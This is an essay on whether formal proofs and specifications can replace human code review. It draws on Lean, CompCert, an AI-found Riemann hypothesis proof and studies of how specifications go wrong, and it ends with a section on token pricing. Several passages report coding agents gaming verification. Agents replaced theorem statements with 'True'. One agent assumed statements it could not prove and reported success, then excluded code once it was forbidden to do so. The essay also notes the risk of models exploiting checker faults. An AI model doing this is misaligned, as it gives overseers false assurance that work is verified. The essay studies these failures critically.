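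Since October, Lean has included proof checkers that are themselves formally verified. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision and proved that it accepts only proofs that are sound in ordinary set theory. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that a bug in the compiler or supporting software could still undermine this guarantee. The developers therefore translated the checker into the programming language Rust, since the same bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

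The software that supports Lean's proof checker is a weakness. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a fault in how Lean cut up text, which made a nonsensical proof of the theorem look checked. The fault was outside the proof checker itself. Developers worry that a model might look for such faults when it cannot find a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not yet seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to.

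### The argument for reading only specifications

If people can trust those parts, the case for replacing most code review with proof is as follows.

- A specification is much shorter than the program it describes.
- Models can write the proofs.
- Checking a proof is cheap.
- The method works for the software that matters.
- Therefore people can read a little and safely accept a lot.

The claim about software that matters depends on whether people can state exactly what they want from ordinary programs and whether they notice when they have stated it wrongly. The other three claims are easier to test with numbers.

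### How long specifications are

The sorting specification takes two lines and the program takes six. The gap widens as programs become more sophisticated. The fast sorting routines in standard libraries can run to hundreds of lines but still have to meet the same two requirements. A model could rewrite such a routine every week, and the specification people have to read would stay the same.

But a specification also depends on definitions. The two lines use `Pairwise` and `count`, which Lean's library already defines. CompCert's central theorem is about as short, but understanding it requires a formal definition of what every C program does. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM that favours generating software from specifications, estimates that 8 to 10 reusable specifications of basic components, such as operating systems and databases, would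 take 100 to 120 person-years, or 10 to 15 person-years each. Many programs could share these specifications, so the effort per program might be small, but people would have to write them first.

*The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete specification of a messy business application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself.

Most verified systems already in use are components with precise jobs, such as compilers, cryptographic libraries and the cores of operating systems. Projects that have benefited from verification in Lean include Cedar, Amazon's language for access permissions, and Cairo, a language for cryptographic proofs. *The Specification Spectrum* puts such projects in the tens of thousands of lines. At 300 lines an hour, the reading speed assumed earlier, a person could read 30,000 lines in about 100 hours. In these projects, proof therefore mainly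 gives people greater certainty about code they could also read, and doesn't yet save them from reading vast amounts of it.

### Whether models can write the proofs

Models have improved very quickly at proving that small programs are correct. Ganguly and colleagues tested EasyProver, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on several established benchmarks. They counted a task as resolved if the system proved either that the program met its specification or that it did not. The earlier results in the table count only proofs that programs were correct.

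| Benchmark | Tasks | An earlier result | EasyProver, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | 189 small programs | 4.9% (2025) | 100% resolved |
| CLEVER | 161 small programs | 54.0% (2026) | 79.0% of the 143 that its version of Lean could run |
| NTP4VC | 600 proof tasks from existing verification projects | 3.0% (2026) | 99.5% resolved |
| AEGIS | 2,000 statements about Rust programs | None | 52.7% proved |

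The researchers built AEGIS because the older benchmarks had become too easy. They had a model write Rust programs for competitive programming problems, then translated the programs into Lean. These programs are harder to verify because they use ordinary computer arithmetic, in which a number can become too large to store, while the numbers in the sorting example have no upper limit. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 66.7% of the statements about easy problems and 37.6% of those about hard ones. A longer time limit or a newer model might raise the total.

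It left 943 statements neither proved nor refuted. In those cases a company would not learn whether its program was correct, and would have to rely on tests or on someone reading the code. When Amrollahi and colleagues tested the older model Claude Opus 4.6 on Verina, about 60% of its programs passed every test, but the model could neither prove them correct nor find a counterexample in 50 attempts at each.

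Most of these benchmarks supply the specification. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had agents write a specification, a program and a proof from the English descriptions in CLEVER. The best agent succeeded on 96.2% of the problems it could fairly attempt. The researchers also judged 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications to be arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators agreed. The Vericoding benchmark supplies the specification for similar tasks in Lean, Dafny and Verus, but its published results date from 2025.

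Success on small programs does not reliably predict success on large ones, where a proof may depend on hundreds of definitions in other files. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) contains 500 proof tasks from real Lean projects, and in February models had only "modest success" on them. They did worst where definitions depended on long chains of other definitions. These results are probably out of date, since the best score on NTP4VC rose from 3% to 99.5% within the year.

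CompCert4Lean is the best evidence that agents can handle a large system. One expert directed parallel agents to move CompCert's verified core from Rocq, an older proof language, to Lean. The original files contained about 149,000 lines, and the job took six weeks. The first version of CompCert had 42,000 lines and took about three person-years. At that pace, 149,000 lines would take more than ten person-years. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interventions gave technical direction. However, the agents had an easier task than CompCert's original developers, because they had a complete set of theorems and proofs to work from.

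The project also shows that people or agents still have to review theorem statements. The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements and left most of the proofs for later. An audit found 1,091 theorem statements that an agent had replaced with `True`, which is trivially provable and gives no information about the compiler. The files had compiled without errors, and a proof checker would have accepted a proof of each statement. Other agents found the problem by comparing the translation with the original, and their reviews and repairs continued for at least 11 rounds before most of the work on proofs began.

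### What proofs cost to write, check and maintain

Formal proofs have become much faster to write. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, writes that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, but line counts exaggerate the achievement, as they do with other code. For example, the company Math Inc. produced about 500,000 lines for another sphere-packing proof and later cut them to about 200,000.

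Software can check a long formal proof much faster than a person can read it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that, for the 17-million-line proof, the checker con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and nanoda took just under 28 minutes on 80. That is about 3.5 and 37 hours of total thread time, respectively. A person reading 300 lines an hour would need about 28 working years.

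Checking a very large proof still takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked a mathematician outside the company to check its Fermat proof, his own machine ran out of memory, and the company gave him access to one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes (Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026)). de Moura warns that the current way of running independent checkers will not work for the libraries of a billion lines or more that some people are proposing, though ordinary verified programs are far smaller than that.

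Proof may save reviewers the most work during maintenance. After the move to Lean, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to improve the compiler while keeping its central theorem intact. Across 29 small programs, code compiled by the best version ran 11.7% faster than code compiled by the original CompCert. The same model working on the Rocq version achieved 2.3%. With only one attempt in each language, the comparison means little. But in both cases the model made substantial changes to the compiler, and nobody had to read them to know that the theorem still held.

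This benefit disappears whenever the specification changes, because people then have to review the new version. Proofs can also stop working when the tools change. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that 2 of the website's 26 Lean files no longer compiled under a newer release of Lean. A model can probably repair such files easily, and the checker will confirm whether the repairs work.

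### The Riemann hypothesis as a case of review

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and published it on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof consisted of 175,187 files of Lean, about 17 million lines, with no paper for people to read. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

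The Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day, although nobody could have read all of it. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) bases the certification on four questions that Xena had set out on 12 November.

| Question | How the community answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had examined the statement |
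| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and reproduced the same proof file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with the statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Several checkers accepted it, including two that come with proofs of their own |

Only the first question requires a person to understand mathematics. The statement concerns the zeta function ζ, which takes complex numbers, numbers with a real and an imaginary part. In ordinary notation it is

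if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6, … and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = ½,

where Re(s) is the real part of s. Each condition needs thought. The function is zero at every negative even number, so without the exception for them the statement would be false. At s = 1 the function has no value, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere, and its library assigns about −0.977 there. An early version of the statement had no exception for 1. Two mathematicians pointed out the danger, since a value of 0 would have made the formal statement false whatever the truth about the real hypothesis. The exception turned out to make no difference, but people had to notice the problem before anyone could settle it (Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*).

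Loeffler and Stoll, who had nothing to do with the proof, wrote this statement before the proof existed. They published it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) with their work on Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Alpöge and Claude therefore could not have chosen a statement that was easier to prove. The release also proves a more general hypothesis about a family of related functions, for which it uses three statements of its own. In all, Artificial Wasteland counts 24 lines that a sceptical reader has to check, including the list of assumptions. Those lines use Mathlib definitions that mathematicians have been reviewing for years, so the day of checking also relied on that earlier human review.

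On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a shorter version of the proof, about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all six checkers he ran accepted it, after five hours. A person could read 76,000 lines of ordinary code in about six weeks, though dense mathematics would take far longer. The shorter version adds little certainty that the hypothesis is true, but it helps because mathematicians also want to know why it is true.

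Certification did not give them that understanding. Rubinstein wrote a guide to the argument with help from several models. Its second version is 265 pages long and still rests on thirteen steps that it does not prove. Similarly, a company that accepted verified code without reading it could be sure that the code met its specification, but its engineers would not learn how the system worked.

### Why mathematics is the favourable case

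The Riemann hypothesis has meant the same thing since 1859, and mathematicians agree on what it is, whereas a company's returns policy may change twice a year and two managers may understand it differently. A theorem also doesn't depend on anything in the outside world, such as a database, a payment provider or what a customer types.

A theorem only has to be true, but users also want programs to be fast and convenient. The sorting program above is correct but slow, since doubling the length of a list can quadruple the time it takes. The two-line specification doesn't include speed, so a checker would accept a program that took a year to sort a long list. A company could add a time limit to the specification, but someone would first have to realize it was needed.

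The proof also received exceptional attention. Dozens of people compiled it within a day, and experts had already argued over a single condition in its statement. Few ordinary pull requests get even one careful reader, and their specifications would probably get no more attention.

OpenAI released 722 papers in October, and about 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 of those cases, according to Xena, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. Even in mathematics, a formal statement can also be too long for anyone to check quickly. Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. AI wrote them, and in mid-November Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The strongest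 evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem could be proved from them, since a serious mistake would probably have made it false.

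## Whether a specification says what was meant

A proof checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what the hospital, shop or user wanted. Someone who reads only the specification therefore has to notice when it is wrong. The usual objection to replacing review with proof is that it only moves the work of review to the specification.

### Specifications that allow too much

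If the sorting specification required only ascending order, a program could meet it by throwing the list away:

```lean
def Ascending (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs : List Nat, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

def lazySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem lazySort_ok : Ascending lazySort := fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

The proof takes one line, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. If a company rewards agents for getting proofs accepted, a gap like this in the specification gives them an easy way to earn the reward.

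Many specifications have a precondition, which describes the inputs a program has to handle, and a postcondition, which describes what must be true of the result. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VerusEval* that every program passes if no input can satisfy the precondition or if every result satisfies the postcondition. Most mistakes are harder to see. In one of their examples, a function should return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The model's specification required the result to have the right length, but not to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and still meet the specification.

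A specification can also be too strict and rule out correct results. That mistake is easier to discover, because a correct program will fail the proof and somebody will have to find out why.

### A rule about patient records

Suppose a hospital's policy is that staff may open a patient's record only if they are clinicians treating that patient. A model turns the policy into

mayRead(u, p) ⟺ clinician(u) ∧ ∃e (patient(e) = p ∧ u ∈ team(e)).

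Under the specification, a user may read a patient's record if and only if the user is a clinician and was on the team for some episode of that patient's care. The model then writes a program that looks up the episodes, and it proves that the program follows this rule for every user and patient.

The policy requires that the clinician *is treating* the patient, but the formula has no dates. A doctor who set the patient's broken wrist in 2019 can therefore open the record in 2026 and read a psychiatrist's notes. The proof is valid, and any tests the model derives from the formula will pass. A reviewer who compares the formula with the policy piece by piece will find the clinician, the patient and the treatment all present.

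Requiring that the episode has not ended would fix this, but it would lock out a nurse who finishes her notes the morning after the patient goes home. It would also stop an emergency doctor from opening the record of an unconscious patient who has just arrived and has no episode yet. The hospital has to decide how to handle these cases, because the one-sentence policy does not settle them. The rule also covers only opening a record, so if the search page shows a diagnosis beside each name, anyone who can search can read it.

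### Whether people notice mistakes in specifications

The best-known experiments use signal temporal logic, a language for stating how something must behave over time, such as "reach the flag within 30 steps and never touch a red player". In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people specifications for a player in a simple capture-the-flag game. For each specification, participants judged whether every route it allowed would win.

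Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so approving all of them unread would have scored about 50%. Participants were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. The researchers suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning route. Translating the formulas into English made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but were just as confident when they were wrong.

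*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, tested whether working through examples would help. Some of the 55 participants had to draw routes that supported their answer, and for some of them a program checked that the specification allowed those routes. Accuracy was 66% and 67% in the two groups that drew routes and 62% in the group that did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%.

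Most of these participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to programmers. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, report an experiment with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. Each judged whether model-written postconditions for ten short functions were correct. They recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. The worst result was for a function that finds the elements two lists share, where only 10% spotted the incorrect postcondition. More experienced programmers did no better.

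Plain-language explanations did not improve accuracy overall. Explanations that left out part of the postcondition made people less accurate than exact explanations did, and more confident than having no explanation did.

If 100 of 1,000 specifications were wrong and reviewers performed as these programmers did, they would approve 51 of the wrong ones and 665 of the 900 right ones. The share of wrong specifications would fall only from 10% to about 7%, and the reviewers would reject 235 right ones.

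Each incorrect postcondition in this experiment rejected at least one correct result, a kind of mistake that a failed proof can expose. Omissions like the one in the hospital's rule are more dangerous, and the experiment provides less evidence about them. Participants rated how completely each postcondition described its function. For the correct postconditions, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with a separate measure of how many bugs each one could catch.

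Asking people whether a specification looks right is therefore a poor test of it. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated specifications from several tools and largely agreed that SpecSyn's were accurate. The study did not measure whether the students would have noticed an incorrect specification.

Experts with enough time can do much better than these participants, who spent about two minutes on each postcondition. Two mathematicians noticed the possible problem with a single missing condition in the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Siu and colleagues also cite research on Z, an older specification language, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training. A company could employ a few specialists to read specifications, but their time would then limit how much it could safely release.

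### Where verified systems still fail

If specifications are the weak point, faults in verified software should occur mostly in the specifications and in the code around the verified part. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that coordinate several computers and come with proofs, and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers. The bugs were in the specifications, in the unverified code that connects the verified part to everything else, and in supporting tools, according to a passage from the paper that Faria (2017) quotes in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves.

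MIT's teaching notes, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, point out that a specification can guarantee too little or too much. Their example is whether it guarantees that the system carries out each request at most once. If a payment system's specification omits that guarantee, a verified program could charge a customer twice when the network delivers a request twice.

The verified compiler CompCert has a similar record. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that none of the known problems were in the verified parts, and that most were in the last step, which expands and prints the assembly instructions. Verification tools have bugs too. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that researchers found fifty in Frama-C, a tool that checks C programs against specifications, by running it on many randomly generated programs.

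Ordinary quality checks can miss faults in specifications for a long time. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found serious faults in the specifications of a project whose developers had recommended code review and coverage reports, which show the lines a check has run, as ways to gain confidence in them. Some of the faults had survived for years. One cause was final checks that could never fail because the program could never reach them.

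These systems all predate coding agents. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that agents wrote and verified under light supervision. The verification tool proved all 49,280 statements it had to check, but the software still had faults. One program was supposed to create encryption keys by combining four values in a fixed order, but the agent had swapped two of them. The program still completed the opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used program for secure connections, but the first encrypted message failed. In another program, a routine was correct only for the smallest of several security settings, and published test values for the larger settings exposed the mistake.

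The agents had proved only that certain errors, such as reading outside the allowed memory, could not occur while either program ran. Nobody had specified the order of the four values, so no proof could have caught the swap. The faults were discovered because OpenSSH and the test values came from people who had not made the same mistake.

### Models that write specifications

Models can translate plain language into formal specifications, which would save people from learning a specification language. *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, a survey of this work by Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, reports that one tool converted 71% of a set of automotive requirements from Bosch. They found that models wrote single assertions more reliably than complete specifications. In their own experiments, an expert in formal methods checked every specification.

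*Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) presents a system that breaks the job into small steps. In one example, a program is given a rectangular grid with walls in some cells. A single bomb clears its own row and column, and the program has to find a position that clears every wall, if there is one. Expecto first has a model write the overall statement using two terms it has not yet defined, "valid position" and "clears all walls". The model then defines each term, introducing further terms if necessary, until nothing is left undefined. At each step it proposes three versions, so the system can try another if one fails.

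Expecto checks each version of the specification against examples of correct answers, even before the specification is complete. Suppose the model defines a valid position by counting rows and columns from 0, while the problem counts from 1. One example has a single-cell grid and the answer (1, 1), but the model's definition allows only (0, 0) in that grid. No definition of "clears all walls" could make the specification accept that answer, so a logic program called a solver reports a contradiction and the model tries again. Without any examples, Expecto can check only that the specification is possible to satisfy and not true of everything.

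| Tasks | Number | Judged correct | Too permissive | Too strict, or both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, short Python problems | 164 | 103 (63%) | 42 (26%) | 19 (12%) |
| APPS, competition problems | 127 | 59 (46%) | 51 (40%) | 17 (13%) |
| Defects4J, methods from real Java programs | 501 | 42 (8%) | 401 (80%) | 58 (12%) |

Giving Expecto three examples per problem raised the number of correct specifications on APPS from 40 to 59. But Lee and Heo used tests to judge correctness, so some of the 59 could still be wrong in cases that no test covered.

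Expecto used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, and Sosso and colleagues found that newer models do much better on short problems. The Java result is more worrying, because four fifths of those specifications accepted the known bug. Each method's only plain-language description was a comment in the code, as is common in real software, and a better model cannot recover a requirement that nobody wrote down.

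### When one model writes everything

The online shop's agent mistakenly counted the 30 days for returns from the order date. If it also writes the specification, it will probably repeat the mistake there and then prove its program correct by that specification. Two reviewers with correlated errors may still disagree occasionally, but here a single misreading produces both the program and the specification used to check it.

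*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far faulty code misleads a model that writes specifications. The researchers gave three models 1,403 small C programs with their requirements, without revealing that 903 of the programs were wrong. If a program is wrong, a proof that it meets a good specification should fail. Each model produced a specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. Many of the other specifications contained syntax errors, were wrong in some other way or were too complicated for the researchers' tests to classify.

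With GPT-5.5's specifications, the tool accepted 33 of the 903 wrong programs (about 4%). In 27 of those cases the specification appeared to have copied the program's mistake, and in the other six it was too weak. The tool accepted only 126 of the 500 correct programs (about 25%), but that was still a higher rate than for the wrong ones. A successful proof was therefore useful evidence that a program was correct, though much weaker evidence than the word "proved" suggests.

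One correct program shows how a specification can copy the code. The program counts the cells in a diamond-shaped pattern with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote a specification that required the result to equal 2n(n − 1) + 1, and the tool proved it immediately. When GPT-5.5 was also given the requirement, which describes how each diamond grows from the one before, it specified that process, and the tool could not complete the proof. If the formula in the code had been wrong, the model given only the code would have copied the wrong formula, and the specification would have been just as easy to prove.

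*VerusEval* examined 13,716 files in which models had written specifications and proofs for Rust programs. Of the files that the verification tool accepted, only 42.3% passed all three further checks, which looked for empty specifications, tested them on examples and compared them with a reference. Some of the rest may be fine, because a comparison can fail simply because the tool cannot find a proof. Reference specifications can also be wrong. The researchers reviewed 61 that looked suspicious and found probable defects in 36. After one of these was repaired, 10 of the 11 files that had failed to match it did match.

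In Philipp's project, an agent told the tool to assume the statements it could not prove, and then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded code from the proof in many places. Philipp could not ban exclusions outright, because the tool cannot check some code, such as the part that handles network connections.

Several partial remedies bring in information that does not come from the same reading of the requirement:

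- **Examples from the user.** The shop's manager could supply one order that arrived three weeks late, with the correct last day for returns. That single example would contradict the agent's specification.
- **Deliberately faulty programs.** In *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019), a developer made 32 faulty versions of a program and checked that none of them could pass the proof. If a faulty version passes, the specification is missing something. But small changes to the hospital's program would not reveal the missing date, because the program never had a date condition to remove.
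- **Questions about specific cases.** A tool could ask the hospital, "Dr Lee treated this patient in 2019. May she open the record today?" Siu and colleagues recommend showing people examples along with the specification, and asking them to choose between several specifications instead of approving one.
- **Independent specifications.** Two people or models can each formalise the requirement without seeing the other's version, and a solver can look for a case where the two disagree. If both make the same mistake, it will find none.

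Questions about specific cases seem the most promising for ordinary users, since a hospital manager can answer the one about Dr Lee without reading a formula. But the evidence is mixed, because participants in Hurley and colleagues' experiment who drew their own examples did no better. A tool might do better by picking cases where two plausible specifications give different answers, but the experiment did not test this.

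A different approach is to have the model write down what the program is required to do before it works from the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried this and let the models revise their specifications using feedback from the verification tool. The share of wrong programs that got a faithful specification rose from 25% to 29%, so most still lacked one. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite each requirement in structured English and then translate that into logic, aiming to leave people less to check.

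### What is hard to specify

Much of what people want from software has no exact definition. The agents in Philipp's project also built a messaging program with its own windows and graphics. He notes that no proof could establish whether the interface was smooth, looked acceptable or had a sound overall design. A designer can require every button to be at least a certain size, but a page can meet dozens of such rules and still confuse people.

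Prose is harder still to specify. A program could check that every case cited in a court filing exists and that each quotation matches the original, but not that the argument is persuasive or that a summary gives the right weight to an inconvenient fact. A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Good advice also depends on the person who asks. Whether someone should leave a job may depend on a sick parent they have not mentioned, and two sensible advisers who knew everything about the situation might still disagree.

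Requirements also change. If the shop starts counting from the delivery of the last parcel in an order, the program still provably meets its specification, but that specification describes the old policy until someone notices and updates it. Companies that automate more of their work may make their rules simpler and more exact. That would make specifications easier to write, though simpler rules are not always fairer.

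### Less exact checks and partial specifications

For most software, it may be better to have a model compare the program directly with the plain-language requirement. This check is less reliable than a proof, but it can cover requirements that nobody has formalised. It also costs little, and a mistake on a returns page is usually easy to correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues found some support for this approach when they tested HoarePrompt, a method in which a model describes in ordinary language what should be true at each point in a program and then judges whether the program meets its requirement. HoarePrompt was better than model-written formal specifications at predicting which programs were correct.

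The comparison put formal methods at a disadvantage because it counted a program as incorrect whenever the verification tool failed to find a proof within 30 seconds. The models also ran with their reasoning mode switched off. Stronger provers would remove some of the disadvantage, but they would not help when the specification is wrong.

Formal methods can still be useful without a complete specification. For instance, the requirement that a program never reads outside its allowed memory is the same for every program. The tool in Philipp's project generates such checks automatically, so nobody has to write or read a new specification each time an agent writes more code. The agents proved that most of the security software was free of these errors, including several large programs whose full behaviour they did not specify. Philipp estimates, from a rough comparison with one developer, that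 the work took 20 to 40 times less human time than verification by hand. The proofs ruled out a common source of security flaws but did not detect the swapped values, so the project still needed tests against other people's software.

A rule against leaking data can also cover a whole system in one statement. For the hospital, it could be:

If two databases differ only in records that user u may not read, u sees exactly the same thing in both.

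The statement covers the search page, printed reports and error messages without describing any of them. If an agent adds a hundred new pages, the statement stays the same length, and a page that shows a forbidden diagnosis will fail the proof. In practice the hospital would have to allow exceptions, since even a count of occupied beds depends on records that most staff may not read. The statement also leaves out how long the system takes to respond, which can reveal secrets. Philipp tested timing separately in the encryption software.

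The rule still depends on the definition of who may read what. With the hospital's original formula, the doctor from 2019 would still see everything. But reviewers could concentrate on that one definition, and the hospital could spare several people to test it on difficult cases before any agent wrote code.

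## Paying by the token and the length of answers

Language models produce text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and 400 tokens of English make about 300 words. Many providers charge for each token, which seems to give them a reason to make answers longer, and longer answers would give people more to review.

- A provider's revenue rises with the number of tokens its model produces.
- Providers can influence that number.
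- Buyers cannot judge how many tokens a task needed.
- Providers act on the incentive.
- Therefore models write more than buyers need, and people have more to review.

A provider could increase the bill in several ways, but only a longer answer gives people more to read.

| What the provider does | Effect on the bill | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Reports more tokens than the model produced | Rises | None |
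| Has the model do more hidden reasoning before answering | Rises | Perhaps a longer wait |
| Has the model write a longer answer | Rises | More to read |

### Charging for tokens the model did not produce

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) studies misreported token counts with a principal-agent model, in which a principal pays an agent to do a job but cannot see everything the agent does. Here the buyer sees only the text and the reported tokens, while the provider also knows which tokens the model produced. The provider's profit on an answer is the price of the reported tokens minus the cost of generating the answer and the cost of any deception.

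A provider can deceive buyers about the number of tokens used because a model can build the same text from different tokens. The conference summary of *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* gives the example of "Damascus", which can be one token or four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus"). A provider whose model produced one token could report four and charge four times as much for the same word.

Publishing the probability of each token would make some false reports look implausible. The researchers prove that finding the longest plausible way to split a text is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest split. With one small model, a simple search for longer splits allowed overcharging of up to 11.2% when the model could choose from a wide range of tokens, and 0.28% when the range was narrower.

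The researchers propose charging by the character instead of by the token. Their proof covers any scheme in which the price of an answer is the sum of the prices of its tokens.

1. Suppose two ways of splitting the same text have different prices. A provider whose model used the cheaper split gains by reporting the more expensive one. To remove the reason to misreport, every split of a text must therefore cost the same.
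2. One possible split is into single characters. The price of any text must therefore equal the sum of the prices of its characters.
3. If the price depends only on the characters, no split earns more than another, so the provider gains nothing by misreporting.

If every character costs the same, the only scheme that works is a fixed price per character. At an average of four characters per token, $15 per million tokens becomes $3.75 per million characters. The provider's average profit stays about the same, but some answers become more profitable and others less, because the cost of generating them still depends on the number of tokens. In a test with one small model and an average margin of 40%, about 93% of answers made a profit.

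Charging by the character would also help customers of honest providers. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) reports that identical answers from an OpenAI model had different prices for at least 7% of prompts in Turkish and Swahili.

Charging by the character removes the profit from splitting "Damascus" differently, but as Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge, a provider could still earn more by making the model wordier. At $3.75 per million characters, an extra 1,600-character paragraph about the city's history would bring in 0.6 cents, the same as 400 extra tokens at the old price.

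### Computation that adds little quality

Test-time compute is the computation a model does while answering. A provider can increase it by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it write many answers and choosing one. Users often pay for this work without seeing it. Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Compute Games* that providers have a reason to use too much test-time compute.

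In their example, two providers each offer a low and a high setting and charge 25% above cost. The user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. The last three columns follow from these assumptions.

| Provider and setting | Accuracy | Cost | Price | User's gain after paying | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 |
| A, high | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 |
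| B, low | 50% | $0.50 | $0.63 | $0.38 | $0.13 |
| B, high | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 |

The user prefers A whichever settings the two providers choose, so A can quadruple its profit by using the high setting. This halves the user's gain. The extra accuracy is worth 40 cents to the user but costs 75 cents to produce, so the combined gain of user and provider falls from $1.15 to $0.80.

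A can choose the high setting only because B is a weak competitor. If B offered the user a gain of 60 cents, A would lose the user by choosing it. More generally, if users always choose the best deal, the leading provider adds as much computation as it can while still offering a better deal than its closest rival.

The researchers simulated such markets using small open models and school mathematics problems. With nine models that did not reason before answering, the combined gain was 16% below the best possible. With three reasoning models, it was about 0.6% below. These figures depend on the assumption that every increase in computation raises the provider's profit per answer, which does not hold under a flat fee.

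In one proposed auction, each provider bids a quality and a price. A platform gives the job to the provider whose quality, valued in money, exceeds its price by the most. It then sets the payment so that the user gains as much as the runner-up offered. The winner keeps the rest, so each provider does best by choosing the setting where the value of its quality exceeds its cost by the most.

In the example, A would choose the low setting. B's best offer would give the user a gain of 50 cents, so A would receive 90 cents for a 70% accurate answer that cost 25 cents to produce. The combined gain would return to $1.15, but the user's share would be slightly less than the 55 cents in the ordinary market. Users did better in the simulations, where the auction raised their gain by 29% with the nine models and 2.8% with the three.

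An auction like this requires someone to measure quality, which is much easier for mathematics problems than for legal advice. The quality score would also have to include a deduction for reading time, or a correct three-page answer would score as well as a correct one-line answer.

Hidden reasoning might also make the visible output longer. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of model-written code, found no direct measurement of whether longer reasoning leads to longer code.

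### What a longer answer earns and what it costs to read

Suppose a provider charges $15 per million tokens and its model writes 800 tokens where 400 would have been enough. The provider earns an extra 0.6 cents. The extra 400 tokens are about 300 words, which take 1.2 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If the reader's time is worth $60 an hour, that costs them $1.20, or 200 times what the provider earns from the extra tokens.

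If the provider halved its answers to 400 tokens and doubled its price to $30 per million, it would still earn 1.2 cents per answer, at a lower cost, and the reader would save $1.20. But a buyer comparing price lists would see only the doubled price, because the lists do not show how many tokens each model uses for the same job. Buyers would have to test that on their own work.

The gap is larger for code. A line of ten tokens earns the provider 0.015 cents, while reading it at 300 lines an hour costs 20 cents.

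But the finished code accounts for very little of a coding agent's bill. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that in real sessions where agents wrote the code, every 100 lines that users saved took a median of 2.7 million tokens and cost a median of $2.71. At ten tokens a line, those 100 lines contain about 1,000 tokens. Most of the other tokens come from work such as reading files, reasoning and writing code that nobody keeps. A provider would therefore earn much more by making agents work longer than by making the final code longer. Longer code does raise later bills, though, because agents have to read it again.

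### How easily providers can lengthen answers

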